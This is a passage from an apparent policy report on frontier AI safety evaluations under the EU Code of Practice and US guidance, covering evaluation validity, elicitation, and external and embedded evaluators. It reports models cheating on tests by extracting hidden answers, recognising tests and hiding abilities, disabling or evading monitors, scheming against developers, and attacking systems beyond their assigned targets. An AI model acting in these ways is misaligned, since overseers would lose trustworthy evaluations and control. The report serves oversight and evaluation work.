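| Ownership | Managing the risks and responding to serious incidents | Executives in charge of research or products |
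| Support and monitoring | Conducting risk assessments and checking how others manage risk | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't run research or products |
| Assurance | Checking that the whole process works | Internal audit, with outside help where appropriate |

The third row matters most to an evaluation team. The Code's arrangement puts risk assessment under an executive who is not responsible for building or selling models. In many companies, evaluators would naturally report to the head of research, who has the models and the computing power. A company can depart from the Code's arrangement, but it must then show that its evaluators are independent enough.

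Suppose that two days before a launch, testers find that a model may have reached a new tier. The head of product has to manage that risk but also wants to launch on time. The chief risk officer can insist on an accurate assessment, and the board committee can question a decision to go ahead. Internal audit can later check whether anyone pressured the testers to change their findings.

The Code doesn't specify who has the final say in this dispute, but it requires the company to explain in its model report how it reached the decision and whether outside evaluators influenced it. A signatory's framework must also describe how the company allocates responsibility, so Google DeepMind's unnamed "governance function" would not be enough for the EU.

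The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) focuses on this division of responsibilities on the grounds that it most needs clarification. The paper analyses the Code's wording and purpose, compares its requirements with practice in other safety-critical industries, and gives companies a detailed checklist.

The Code also requires boards to oversee the allocation of staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible for managing these risks. Safety tests compete with model training for computing power, so a chief risk officer who needs the head of research's approval for every test run has little independence.

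## What counts as a sound evaluation

Evaluators with enough independence and computing power can still reach the wrong answer if their tests are poor. Appendix 3 of the European Commission's Code sets a quality standard for the tests in a full assessment. The US state laws have no equivalent. The Code leaves signatories some choice in how they show they meet the standard, so the records in the last column below are examples of good evidence.

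| Requirement | What a team would do | Record that would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | Run enough tasks, repeat them and check the logs for faults | Sample-size calculation, error ranges, full logs |
| External validity | Compare the test with real use and vary the setting | List of differences and their likely effects |
| Reproducibility | Fix the model version, code and settings | Archive of all three, plus the result of an independent rerun |
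| Elicitation | Improve prompts, tools and training until the gains level off | Every setup the team tried, with its score |
| Safeguard tests | Have skilled attackers try to get past the protections | Attack log with methods, hours spent and successes |
| Qualified staff | Combine testing specialists with experts on the risk | Qualifications, and who did which part |
| Time, compute and access | Agree on all three before testing starts | Schedule, budget, and any requests the company refused |

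### Valid and reproducible results

Internal validity means that a result is as accurate as possible within the test. The Code's examples include large samples, repeated runs under different conditions, close inspection of what the model did, and keeping test questions out of the training data.

Suppose a company will add safeguards to any model that can solve half of 100 hacking tasks. In the first run, the model solves 40. The 95% confidence interval for that score is about 30% to just under 50%, so the team could report with some confidence that the model is below the threshold.

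Then the team reads the logs and finds that a tool crashed in 12 of the failed tasks and the model refused to try another 8. The team repairs the tool, switches to a version of the model without refusals, and reruns those 20 tasks, of which the model solves 15. But in 4 of the original 40 successes, the model had copied the answer from a file that testers had left behind, and it fails those tasks once they remove the file. The corrected score is 51 (40 + 15 − 4).

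The first range accounted for chance but not for a broken tool. The new range is about 41% to 61%, so the team can't tell whether the model is above or below the threshold. Under the Code, the company's safety margin has to allow for this uncertainty, which in practice probably means adding the safeguards.

Evaluators can also inflate a score by tuning their prompts on the same tasks they use for the final result. In its guidance *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It recommends splitting the tasks into three separate sets, with a few for exploration, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% for the final score.

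With 100 tasks, about 25 would count toward the final score, and the margin of error would be roughly 20 percentage points either way. A team that wants a margin of 10 points needs about 100 tasks for the final score alone. The guidance treats its percentages as a rule of thumb because the number of tasks in each set matters more than the set's share of the total.

External validity means that a result is a reasonable guide to what the model would do outside the test. The Code suggests documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. A useful record also includes whether each difference is likely to raise or lower the result. For example, a practice network with nobody watching for intruders makes attacks look easier than they are, while a test with poor hacking tools makes them look harder.

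A result is reproducible if someone else can get a consistent result with the same data, code and conditions. Companies that host the same model may compress its weights differently or limit how much text it can read, so the model's name alone doesn't fully specify the conditions. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science therefore recommends recording the host, the exact version of the code and all the settings.

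Publishing the questions would make a test easier to reproduce, but future models might then train on them. The Code accepts the secure release of test data to the AI Office instead. The company Scale AI developed DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, with the US government. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale also withheld the data so that models would not have seen it before.

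### Matching the effort of an attacker

The Code requires state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk that testers fail to bring out an ability or that the model hides it. At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation skill of the people likely to misuse the model, and the test setup must match the model's expected use. If a company plans to sell a model with a web browser and a code editor, a test without those tools doesn't meet the standard.

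The first minimum is hard to apply because the Code doesn't specify how capable those people are. It does define one type of attacker in its provisions on protecting model weights from theft, a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. If a criminal group of that size spent four months misusing a model, it would put in 40 person-months, compared with about five person-months for a team of five evaluators working for 20 business days.

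The evaluators have advantages that partly make up for this. They can use a version of the model without refusals, retrain it on similar tasks and ask its developers for help. But they still need evidence that more work wouldn't have raised the score much. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that a pass rate alone can't provide that evidence. A record of scores over time is more informative. If four rounds of improvements produce scores of 30%, 42%, 47% and 48%, the team is probably near the limit of what its methods can achieve. If the fourth round had added another ten points, stopping there would have been too early.

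Testers can look for hidden ability by training the model briefly on a few sample tasks. If its score on other tasks then jumps from, say, 30% to 70%, the model may have been holding back, since a little training is unlikely to have taught it that much. Or it may just have learned the answer format. Testers need to read its earlier failures to tell which.

### Testing the safeguards

The Code requires more safeguard testing the more a release decision relies on the safeguards. If a model can help build a biological weapon and a company releases it on the grounds that its filters will block such requests, the company has to test the filters thoroughly. The filters need much less testing if the model can't give that help even without them.

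Testers have to consider whether the protections work as planned, whether anyone has got past them, and how likely they are to become less effective. Testers can't answer all three questions with a single success rate. Suppose a filter stops 392 of 400 attempts to get past it, or 98%. If the other eight attempts used eight different tricks, the filter has many small weaknesses. If all eight used the same trick, the company may be able to fix the problem quickly, but until then anyone who learns the trick can get through. Testers should therefore report how many distinct methods worked, how long each took to find, and how long the company took to fix each one.

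### People, time and access

The teams that run evaluations must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. The Code's indicative qualifications are a relevant PhD or equivalent experience, a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used, or three years' work in the field. A team of only machine learning engineers would probably fall short for biological weapons, since it might not notice when a model's confident answer would ruin the experiment.

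Testers also need adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes:

- the version with the fewest safeguards
- the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers
- its activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes text
- its logits, the raw scores it gives to each possible next token
- its gradients, which show how changes to its parameters would affect its output.

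Testers should have relevant information too, such as the developer's standing instructions to the model, earlier test results and some training data. The training data lets them check whether the model has already seen their questions. Deeper access increases the risk of theft, so the Code also requires suitable security during the evaluation.

The 20 business days are an example of a period long enough for most risks and methods, not a fixed minimum. In that time, the team has to adapt the tests, fix faults, run the tests and analyse the results, which is tight if a fault on day 12 forces it to start again. The period is also far too short for some methods. In the novice biology trial by Hong and colleagues, the laboratory work alone took eight weeks.

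Compute can limit an evaluation as much as time can. Testing five setups on 200 tasks, with ten attempts at each, takes 10,000 runs, which costs $200,000 at $20 a run. A team with a fifth of that budget could test only one setup and would have little idea whether another would do better. The Code therefore calls for enough compute for long runs and reruns, and enough engineering support to find the software faults and refusals that lower scores.

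### Voluntary guidance in the United States

The state laws hold a large developer only to the testing method in its own framework. However, a Californian framework must address how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practice. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore become binding under state law if a developer's framework promises to follow a particular document. A promise only to "consider" the document would commit the developer to very little.

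The guidance comes mainly from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In autumn 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The closest American counterpart to Appendix 3 is NIST AI 800-2, which covers choosing automated benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. It doesn't cover uplift studies or attacks on safeguards, so a team that followed it fully would meet only part of the EU standard. CAISI released the initial draft in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The International Network still relied on that draft in its July guidance.

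NIST's companion report AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, presents statistical modeling as a way to make benchmark results more valid. It distinguishes a model's accuracy on a particular set of questions from its accuracy on the wider range of questions that the set represents. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 virology questions correctly. Its accuracy on those questions is exactly 80%, apart from variation between runs, but the estimate for thousands of similar questions ranges from about 72% to 88%. A threshold decision requires the broader estimate because an attacker's questions won't be limited to those on the test. NIST tried its statistical method on 22 models and three benchmarks and found that it measured this uncertainty more efficiently than existing approaches.

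CAISI is extending its guidance to human uplift. On 24 November 2026 it asked for comments on a draft, which NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term federal agencies must now use instead of "artificial intelligence" in official communications, according to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

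Two other drafts are broader. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) lists AI 800-1, on managing misuse risk, as being in its second public draft in January 2025. AI 200-2 sets out a four-stage method for designing a custom assessment of almost any AI system, and its comment period closed on 6 October 2026, according to NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). Neither draft specifies what test result would be good enough for release.

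### One model, three results

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much one scoring choice can matter. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon. *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (eWeek, 2026) explains this as the time people would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A ten-hour horizon therefore describes how long the tasks would take people, not how long the model worked.

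GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated when METR (2026) evaluated it. METR defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup.

METR normally scores cheating as failure, but it also calculated results with those attempts excluded or counted as successes. The last two columns below show how the results compare with two hypothetical thresholds for adding safeguards: eight hours, which METR's draft safety framework uses for other kinds of task, and 40 hours, a normal working week.

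| Scoring of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% range | Above 8 hours? | Above 40 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Yes | No |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes | Yes |
| Success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range | Yes | Yes |

With the eight-hour threshold, the company would add safeguards however METR scored the cheating, but with the 40-hour threshold, its decision would depend on the scoring rule. If a cautious company used the top of each range instead of the central estimate, its figure would reach 40 hours even under the strictest scoring.

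Each rule for scoring cheating has a serious flaw. Counting it as failure gives the lowest estimate of a dangerous ability, even though the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success treats finding an answer as equivalent to doing days of work, although the skill of breaking into a test is itself worrying. Leaving the attempts out removes much of the evidence on long tasks, where it matters most. Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks would take people eight hours or more, according to METR (2026), and without the cheating attempts METR had no data for several informative long tasks.

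METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Relying on that evidence is reasonable for a threshold as high as Critical, since the model would have had to be far ahead of its rivals to meet it, but the evidence would be much weaker for a threshold close to the model's likely ability.

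METR could use the time horizon itself to support a finding of low risk in its earlier evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The range for that time horizon was 75 to 350 minutes, with the top less than five times the bottom. For GPT-5.6 Sol, with cheating excluded, the top was almost 900 times the bottom.

The best solution is to fix the faults and run the tasks again. CAISI recommends closing loopholes, giving models clear rules, and reviewing logs for cheating. Because it has too many logs for people to read, it uses AI models as reviewers. NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how these models score each log against a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, which includes examples. The International Network adds that people should check a sample of the AI reviewers' decisions.

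A handful of logs is too few to reliably detect occasional cheating. The Code requires signatories to give the AI Office at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. If a model cheated in 5% of its runs, five samples would contain no cheating about 77% of the time. The AI Office would need around 60 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, so it should use its power to ask for more.

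Cheating also makes it harder to compare models. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports cheating probabilities of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3 and 78% for Grok on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Counting cheating as failure would therefore lower some companies' scores far more than others'. Mantas Mazeika, a co-author of the benchmark, finds that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control the behaviour. Evaluators should therefore settle the exact wording of the instructions before the test and give every model the same rules.

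### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness means that a model notices it is being tested. The model may then behave better than it otherwise would, or hide what it can do, which can make a result that shows no problems nearly worthless.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models can spot a test. The researchers collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked models which were which. Given one example of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the evaluation as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human baseline was 92%. Models did better on transcripts of agent tasks than on ordinary chats, which is a concern because many tests for loss of control use agent tasks.

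The experiment has two main limits. Asking the models directly may have made them suspect a test when they otherwise wouldn't have, and recognising a test doesn't prove that a model will act differently. However, the models were much weaker than those of late 2026, so current ones are probably better at telling tests from real use. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the evaluation environment.

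Suppose a model disables its monitor in 5% of real jobs but never does so when it recognises a test, and it recognises 90% of tests. Testers would see the behaviour in only 0.5% of runs, and would have about a 22% chance of missing it entirely in 300 runs. If the model recognised 99% of tests, that chance would rise to 86%. In both cases the model would disable its monitor 50,000 times in a million real jobs. More runs of the same test wouldn't help much, because the error comes from the test's artificial setting.

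Evaluators can check the model's reasoning for comments such as "this looks like a test". The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends reporting these comments alongside the results. But it warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers don't yet have an established way to measure this unstated recognition.

Some methods partly address the problem of models recognising that they are being tested. Testers can make the test more realistic, for example by copying the messy files and vague requests of real office work, though a capable model may still notice small inconsistencies. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, can look for activity that appears when the model recognises a test, then suppress it and see whether the model behaves worse. This requires access to the model's activations,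 and suppressing the activity may affect more than the model's awareness of the test.

Companies can also monitor real use, which gives the model fewer signs that it is being tested. However, Mazeika warns that training can teach models to evade monitors if it rewards evasion.

GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, and OpenAI shared incidents from its own monitoring in which the model concealed misbehaviour. METR found this reassuring, because a company that detects such behaviour would probably also detect more dangerous tendencies. This is some evidence that OpenAI's monitoring works, but mostly against misbehaviour that is easy to see. METR would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to hide it. It believes a traditional evaluation before release can't settle this, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

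### What companies report about elicitation

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' reports on elicitation with the requirements of Appendix 3. Only three developers had reported any elicitation methods.

| Developer and model | Methods reported |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Extra reasoning time, tools, and prompts improved after studying failures; versions without refusals in CBRN tests |
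| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Up to 12 attempts at cyber tasks; tools; custom training and prompting, without saying which tests used them |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts at cyber tasks; tools; software that lets the model reflect on its work and try again |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud | None mentioned |

The comparison measures disclosure, so a company in the last row may have done more than it reported. Llama 4 and Grok 4, the models compared for Meta and xAI, also came out before the EU duties began. But if a company reports no testing, an outsider can't tell whether it tested carefully or not at all.

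The leading companies' methods also differ enough to make their scores hard to compare. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, it has a 41% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts, 72% in 12, and 99.5% in 50. The team should choose the number of attempts to fit the threat, because a hacker can often keep trying until something works, whereas a novice following instructions for a toxin may not know which of 50 answers is right. The team should also report the result for a single attempt.

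More recently, METR evaluated a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards and could read the model's raw chain of thought. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and that developers frequently gave it models with reduced or no safeguards. Developers can evidently provide the access that Appendix 3.4 describes, so a signatory would find it hard to argue that its own evaluators must manage without it.

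## Outside evaluators and government testers

A company that tests its own model has a stake in the result, even if its evaluators are careful. The Code therefore requires signatories to bring in external evaluators for most new models, while the state laws let developers choose whether to do so. Government institutes also test models before release, mostly with the developer's consent.

### When the Code requires external evaluators

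Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires a signatory to have independent external evaluators assess each new model for systemic risk, in addition to its own tests. According to METR, the signatory should repeat the external assessment at least every six months for its most capable models. These evaluators need the same access, time and other resources as the company's own team, including the recommended 20 business days.

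A signatory doesn't need an outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through a full assessment. Signatories make this comparison separately for each risk. For example, if a smaller version of a company's leading model is no better than the original at biology or hacking but is more persuasive in conversation, the company could skip the outside evaluation for weapons and cyberattacks but not for manipulation.

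The company makes this comparison itself, so weak elicitation could make a new model look safer than it is. Small increases can also add up. If each of five releases scores two points higher than the one before, comparing each model only with its predecessor would hide a ten-point rise. Evaluators should therefore compare a new model with the last model that outsiders tested.

According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the other exemption applies when a signatory can't find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. The signatory must then account for the missing evidence when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, which in practice means a wider safety margin. A large company would struggle to use this exemption for the best-known risks. OpenAI listed nine outside testers for GPT-5 in 2025, covering biology, hacking, deception and automated research.

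The Code also prohibits signatories from storing or analysing the evaluators' questions or the model's answers without the evaluators' permission. Otherwise a company could learn what the test contains and train its next model to pass it.

The state laws require much less. A large developer only has to disclose how much third-party evaluators were involved, and it can lawfully report no involvement if that is true and it hasn't promised otherwise in its framework.

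### Who counts as qualified and independent

In July 2026, the AI Office presented proposed criteria for external evaluators to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, describes a plan to score evaluators on qualifications and independence. Evaluators should know the risk, have the skills to test for it, and be free of the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. The experts' feedback was positive overall, but they raised some concerns and suggested changes to the criteria for financial and managerial independence.

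A developer could influence an evaluator by having an executive on the evaluator's board, providing most of its income, or deciding which tests it runs. Microsoft's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, was one of the nine testers of GPT-5. The team is highly skilled technically, but Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, so the team should get a low score for financial independence.

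If the AI Office added the scores together, great skill could make up for a serious conflict of interest. A minimum score for each criterion would prevent this, but it would shrink an already small pool of evaluators. The AI Office says its views may change as the field develops, so a developer choosing an evaluator now should record why it considers that evaluator capable and independent.

Evaluators also need to agree with the developer on the kind of work they will do. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, uses the term "confirmatory assessment" for work in which evaluators examine the developer's own tests and judge whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusions. In a robustness assessment, they use independent methods. A confirmatory assessment can find a broken tool or a faulty calculation, but it may miss a danger the developer never thought to test for.

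### What deeper access reveals and what it risks

The Code calls for "adequate" access but doesn't specify what evaluators should get for each model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Main security cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, including versions without refusals or filters; chain of thought | System prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, statements about the company's own tests, details of safeguards | An evaluator could misuse the unfiltered model |
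| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning on the evaluators' data, token probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds the company's testing methods and the model's tool settings | Probabilities can reveal the model's size and design; leaked filter weaknesses could help attackers |
| AL3 | Adds full access to activations, gradients and filters | Adds full test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | Evaluators might reconstruct parts of the model, possibly even its weights; leaked documents could expose trade secrets |

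Charnock and colleagues suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, and AL2 for large jumps in capability. AL3 might suit a model whose release depends on the outside evaluation. They match the levels to the Code's terms "best practice", "state of the art" and "more innovative", but this is their interpretation, not the AI Office's.

AL2 can improve a test, for example by giving the evaluator token probabilities. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who can only ask questions has about a 61% chance of never seeing it in 500 attempts (0.999^500). With token probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the chance of that exact answer directly. This works only for answers the evaluator already has in mind, so it doesn't replace open-ended testing.

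Developers can considerably reduce the security risks by keeping the weights on their own servers, letting evaluators work through a restricted interface, giving them accounts that expire, and logging what they do. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 clearly feasible for frontier companies. That seems right, since companies have already offered most of its features to someone. AL3 is harder to justify for every release because it exposes much more to theft.

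In 2025, outside evaluators often got less time than is recommended even for AL1. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the Future of Life Institute, the longest continuous access before release was two to three weeks for GPT-5 and three to five weeks for Gemini 2.5 Pro. xAI reported more than five weeks for Grok 4 but did not name its evaluators. Charnock and colleagues, however, found no company that appeared to have given evaluators more than 20 business days.

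### Working inside the company

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Apollo Research argues that testing only the final version of the model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development, so it proposes embedded evaluation. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November 2026, defines this as work by independent evaluators with "employee-like access" to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documentation over an extended period.

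Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September 2026 to embed independent evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly backed the idea, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Later that month, companies that signed the White House accord promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). That promise is much weaker than Altman's because a company could meet it with a short document review.

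Evaluators responded with their own proposals. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes a public letter with more than 200 signatures that sets minimum conditions, including broad access, control over findings and protection from retaliation. The AI Evaluator Forum published the letter, and GovAI, a research centre, has published a white paper on the subject. These two organisations are the examples the AI Office gives alongside its definition.

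Apollo Research would organise each assessment around specific claims and publish the results. For scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developer, it proposes four claims for a safety case:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developer.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- The model has not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

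An evaluator with only the finished model could test the second claim and part of the fourth. Testing the first requires training records, and testing the third requires logs of what the model has done inside the company. Evaluators who saw only the incidents that monitors had flagged would miss any that the monitors had missed, so they also need at least a random sample of the other logs.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal, defines four assurance levels for how much confidence an audit can support. They range from an audit within a fixed period to continuous verification that should hold up even if someone is trying to deceive the auditor. By that standard, a few weeks of on-site evaluation is only a first step.

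### What OpenAI's assessors can examine

OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November 2026 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The assessors have different tasks and terms.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | OpenAI selects the staff it can speak to and can withhold some information |
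| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run; a broader assessment of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, reports that Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's access includes unreleased models, versions saved during training, training data and records of flagged behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an on-site review of how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks. Transluce's review is mostly confirmatory, while METR can set its own priorities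 and design its own experiments within the training run it examines.

Critics quickly pointed out that this was not what Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones, whose publisher has sued OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can also approve team members in many cases.

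OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and OpenAI has a process for confirming what they learn informally.

The critics are right that the pilot falls short of employee-like access, because an ordinary researcher can ask a colleague why a training run failed without first involving management. The restriction on talking to staff matters most for Apollo's claim about internal use, because staff may have noticed strange behaviour that never reached an official log. The assessors can still see training data and unreleased models that few outsiders have seen. Their work could expose serious problems, although it can't show that OpenAI has no others.

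The rules on staff contact are especially sensitive because OpenAI had dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them believe the company dismissed them over how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes their account. Either way, other employees may now be more cautious about what they tell evaluators. A confidential channel, with written rules on what staff may share, would help.

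thezvi makes another useful criticism, which is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Alignment tests on a training run wouldn't show, for example, that managers had ignored a warning from their own evaluators.

### Who decides what evaluators publish

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters that both companies were still privately seeking strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic says this does not describe all its discussions. It says that evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. That matters for Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, which Anthropic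 chose as its first embedded evaluator. OpenAI says it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over the whole text.

Companies can legitimately remove some details from a report, such as a training method that competitors could copy or a weakness that attackers could use. But the same details may be essential to the finding. Suppose evaluators discover that a new training method makes a model disable its monitor in 3% of runs. If the company redacts the method, other developers won't know what to avoid, and if it redacts the 3%, readers can't tell whether the problem is serious.

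Apollo's agreement with OpenAI partly addresses this. OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. These terms are sensible, though readers who learn of a refusal still won't know what OpenAI declined to confirm.

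The investigation of the Hugging Face incident by METR and Redwood Research shows how a company can also influence a report without redacting anything. The investigators had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six over three visits, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. According to Reuters, they changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings but acknowledged that, when editing, they took into account the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

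The investigators also had too much material to read themselves and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it. Ryan Greenblatt, one of them, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones. Full access to logs is therefore of limited use without enough people to check them.

### Payment and dependence

Developers choose their evaluators and in some cases pay them. Google DeepMind, for example, paid outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro for their time. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) warns that small organisations can become dependent on the companies they assess. It compares this with the case of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that ignored signs of fraud at Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

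An evaluator that gets $3 million of its $5 million annual income from one developer could lose that money, and with it most of its staff, if it wrote a harsh report. A single developer could not punish a bad result so easily if five developers paid into a common fund a year in advance and someone other than the developers chose the evaluator for each model. The fund would still depend on the industry, so its managers would need protection from developers acting together.

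Evaluators who take no fees still depend on developers for access. They may also own shares in a developer or hope to work for one later. Apollo Research bars staff from evaluating companies in which they have a financial interest, but this rule does not cover the hope of a future job. A ban on working for two laboratories at once, which is under discussion as a way to protect trade secrets, could worsen these conflicts of interest by making a small evaluator dependent on a single client.

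OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report cited by thezvi, and Goodfire turned the offer down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but Goodfire's work for OpenAI looks more like technical help than outside scrutiny.

A forum post, *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, argues that evaluators are subordinate to developers and in practice help with their public relations. A reply to the post points out that lawmakers find it easier to pass rules when people who can enforce them already exist. The reply is persuasive, since Appendix 3.5 would have no effect if no evaluators were available. But the post is right that a developer can advertise an outside evaluation whatever its quality, so the terms of access should be public.

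The AI Office plans to discuss many of these problems at an online workshop in January 2027. The questions include who should grade embedded evaluators, how long they should stay, when a developer may delay a report, and whether evaluators should have cooling-off periods. The answers could shape what the AI Office regards as state of the art, although the Code doesn't currently require embedded evaluation.

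### Government testers

Government institutes don't depend on developers for money, and some can work with classified information about weapons and cyberattacks. Most still need developers to give them access to models.

| Tester | What the developer provides | When | Can it refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Early model versions and details of safeguards | Usually before release | Yes |
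| CAISI | Models, often with reduced or no safeguards, and details of safeguards | Often before release | Yes |
| US reviews under the June 2026 executive order | Access to models that the government selects | Before release | Yes |
| AI Office, Article 92 | Access through an interface or other technical means, including source code | When the AI Office opens an evaluation | No, it risks a fine |

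A right to refuse government testing may be less useful than it looks. If a large developer's published framework promises such testing, the developer would need to change the framework before it could safely refuse.

Developers give the **UK AI Security Institute (AISI)** access voluntarily. AISI received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 22 September 2025 and tested it for misalignment. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have also given AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety filters, along with information about how the filters work and their known weaknesses.

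Testers need time to report back before the developer decides on release. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI considered one option, which is to do most of the testing on an earlier "proxy" model that closely resembles the final one. This would give testers more time, but they would need to check that later training hadn't changed the results.

AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In simulation, the model sometimes attacked systems outside its assigned targets, although nobody had asked it to. The result is a warning about the model's behaviour, but it doesn't measure what an ordinary user could do with the filters on. AISI reported the result on 28 September, more than three weeks after OpenAI began releasing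 the model, so the public couldn't use it to judge the release decision at the time.

AISI did not approve the release, and it has no power to block one. UK AISI considers the science too immature for outside evaluations to certify that a system is safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make results informative beyond the settings in which evaluators test a model. A company that advertises government testing as proof of safety would therefore claim more than the testers do.

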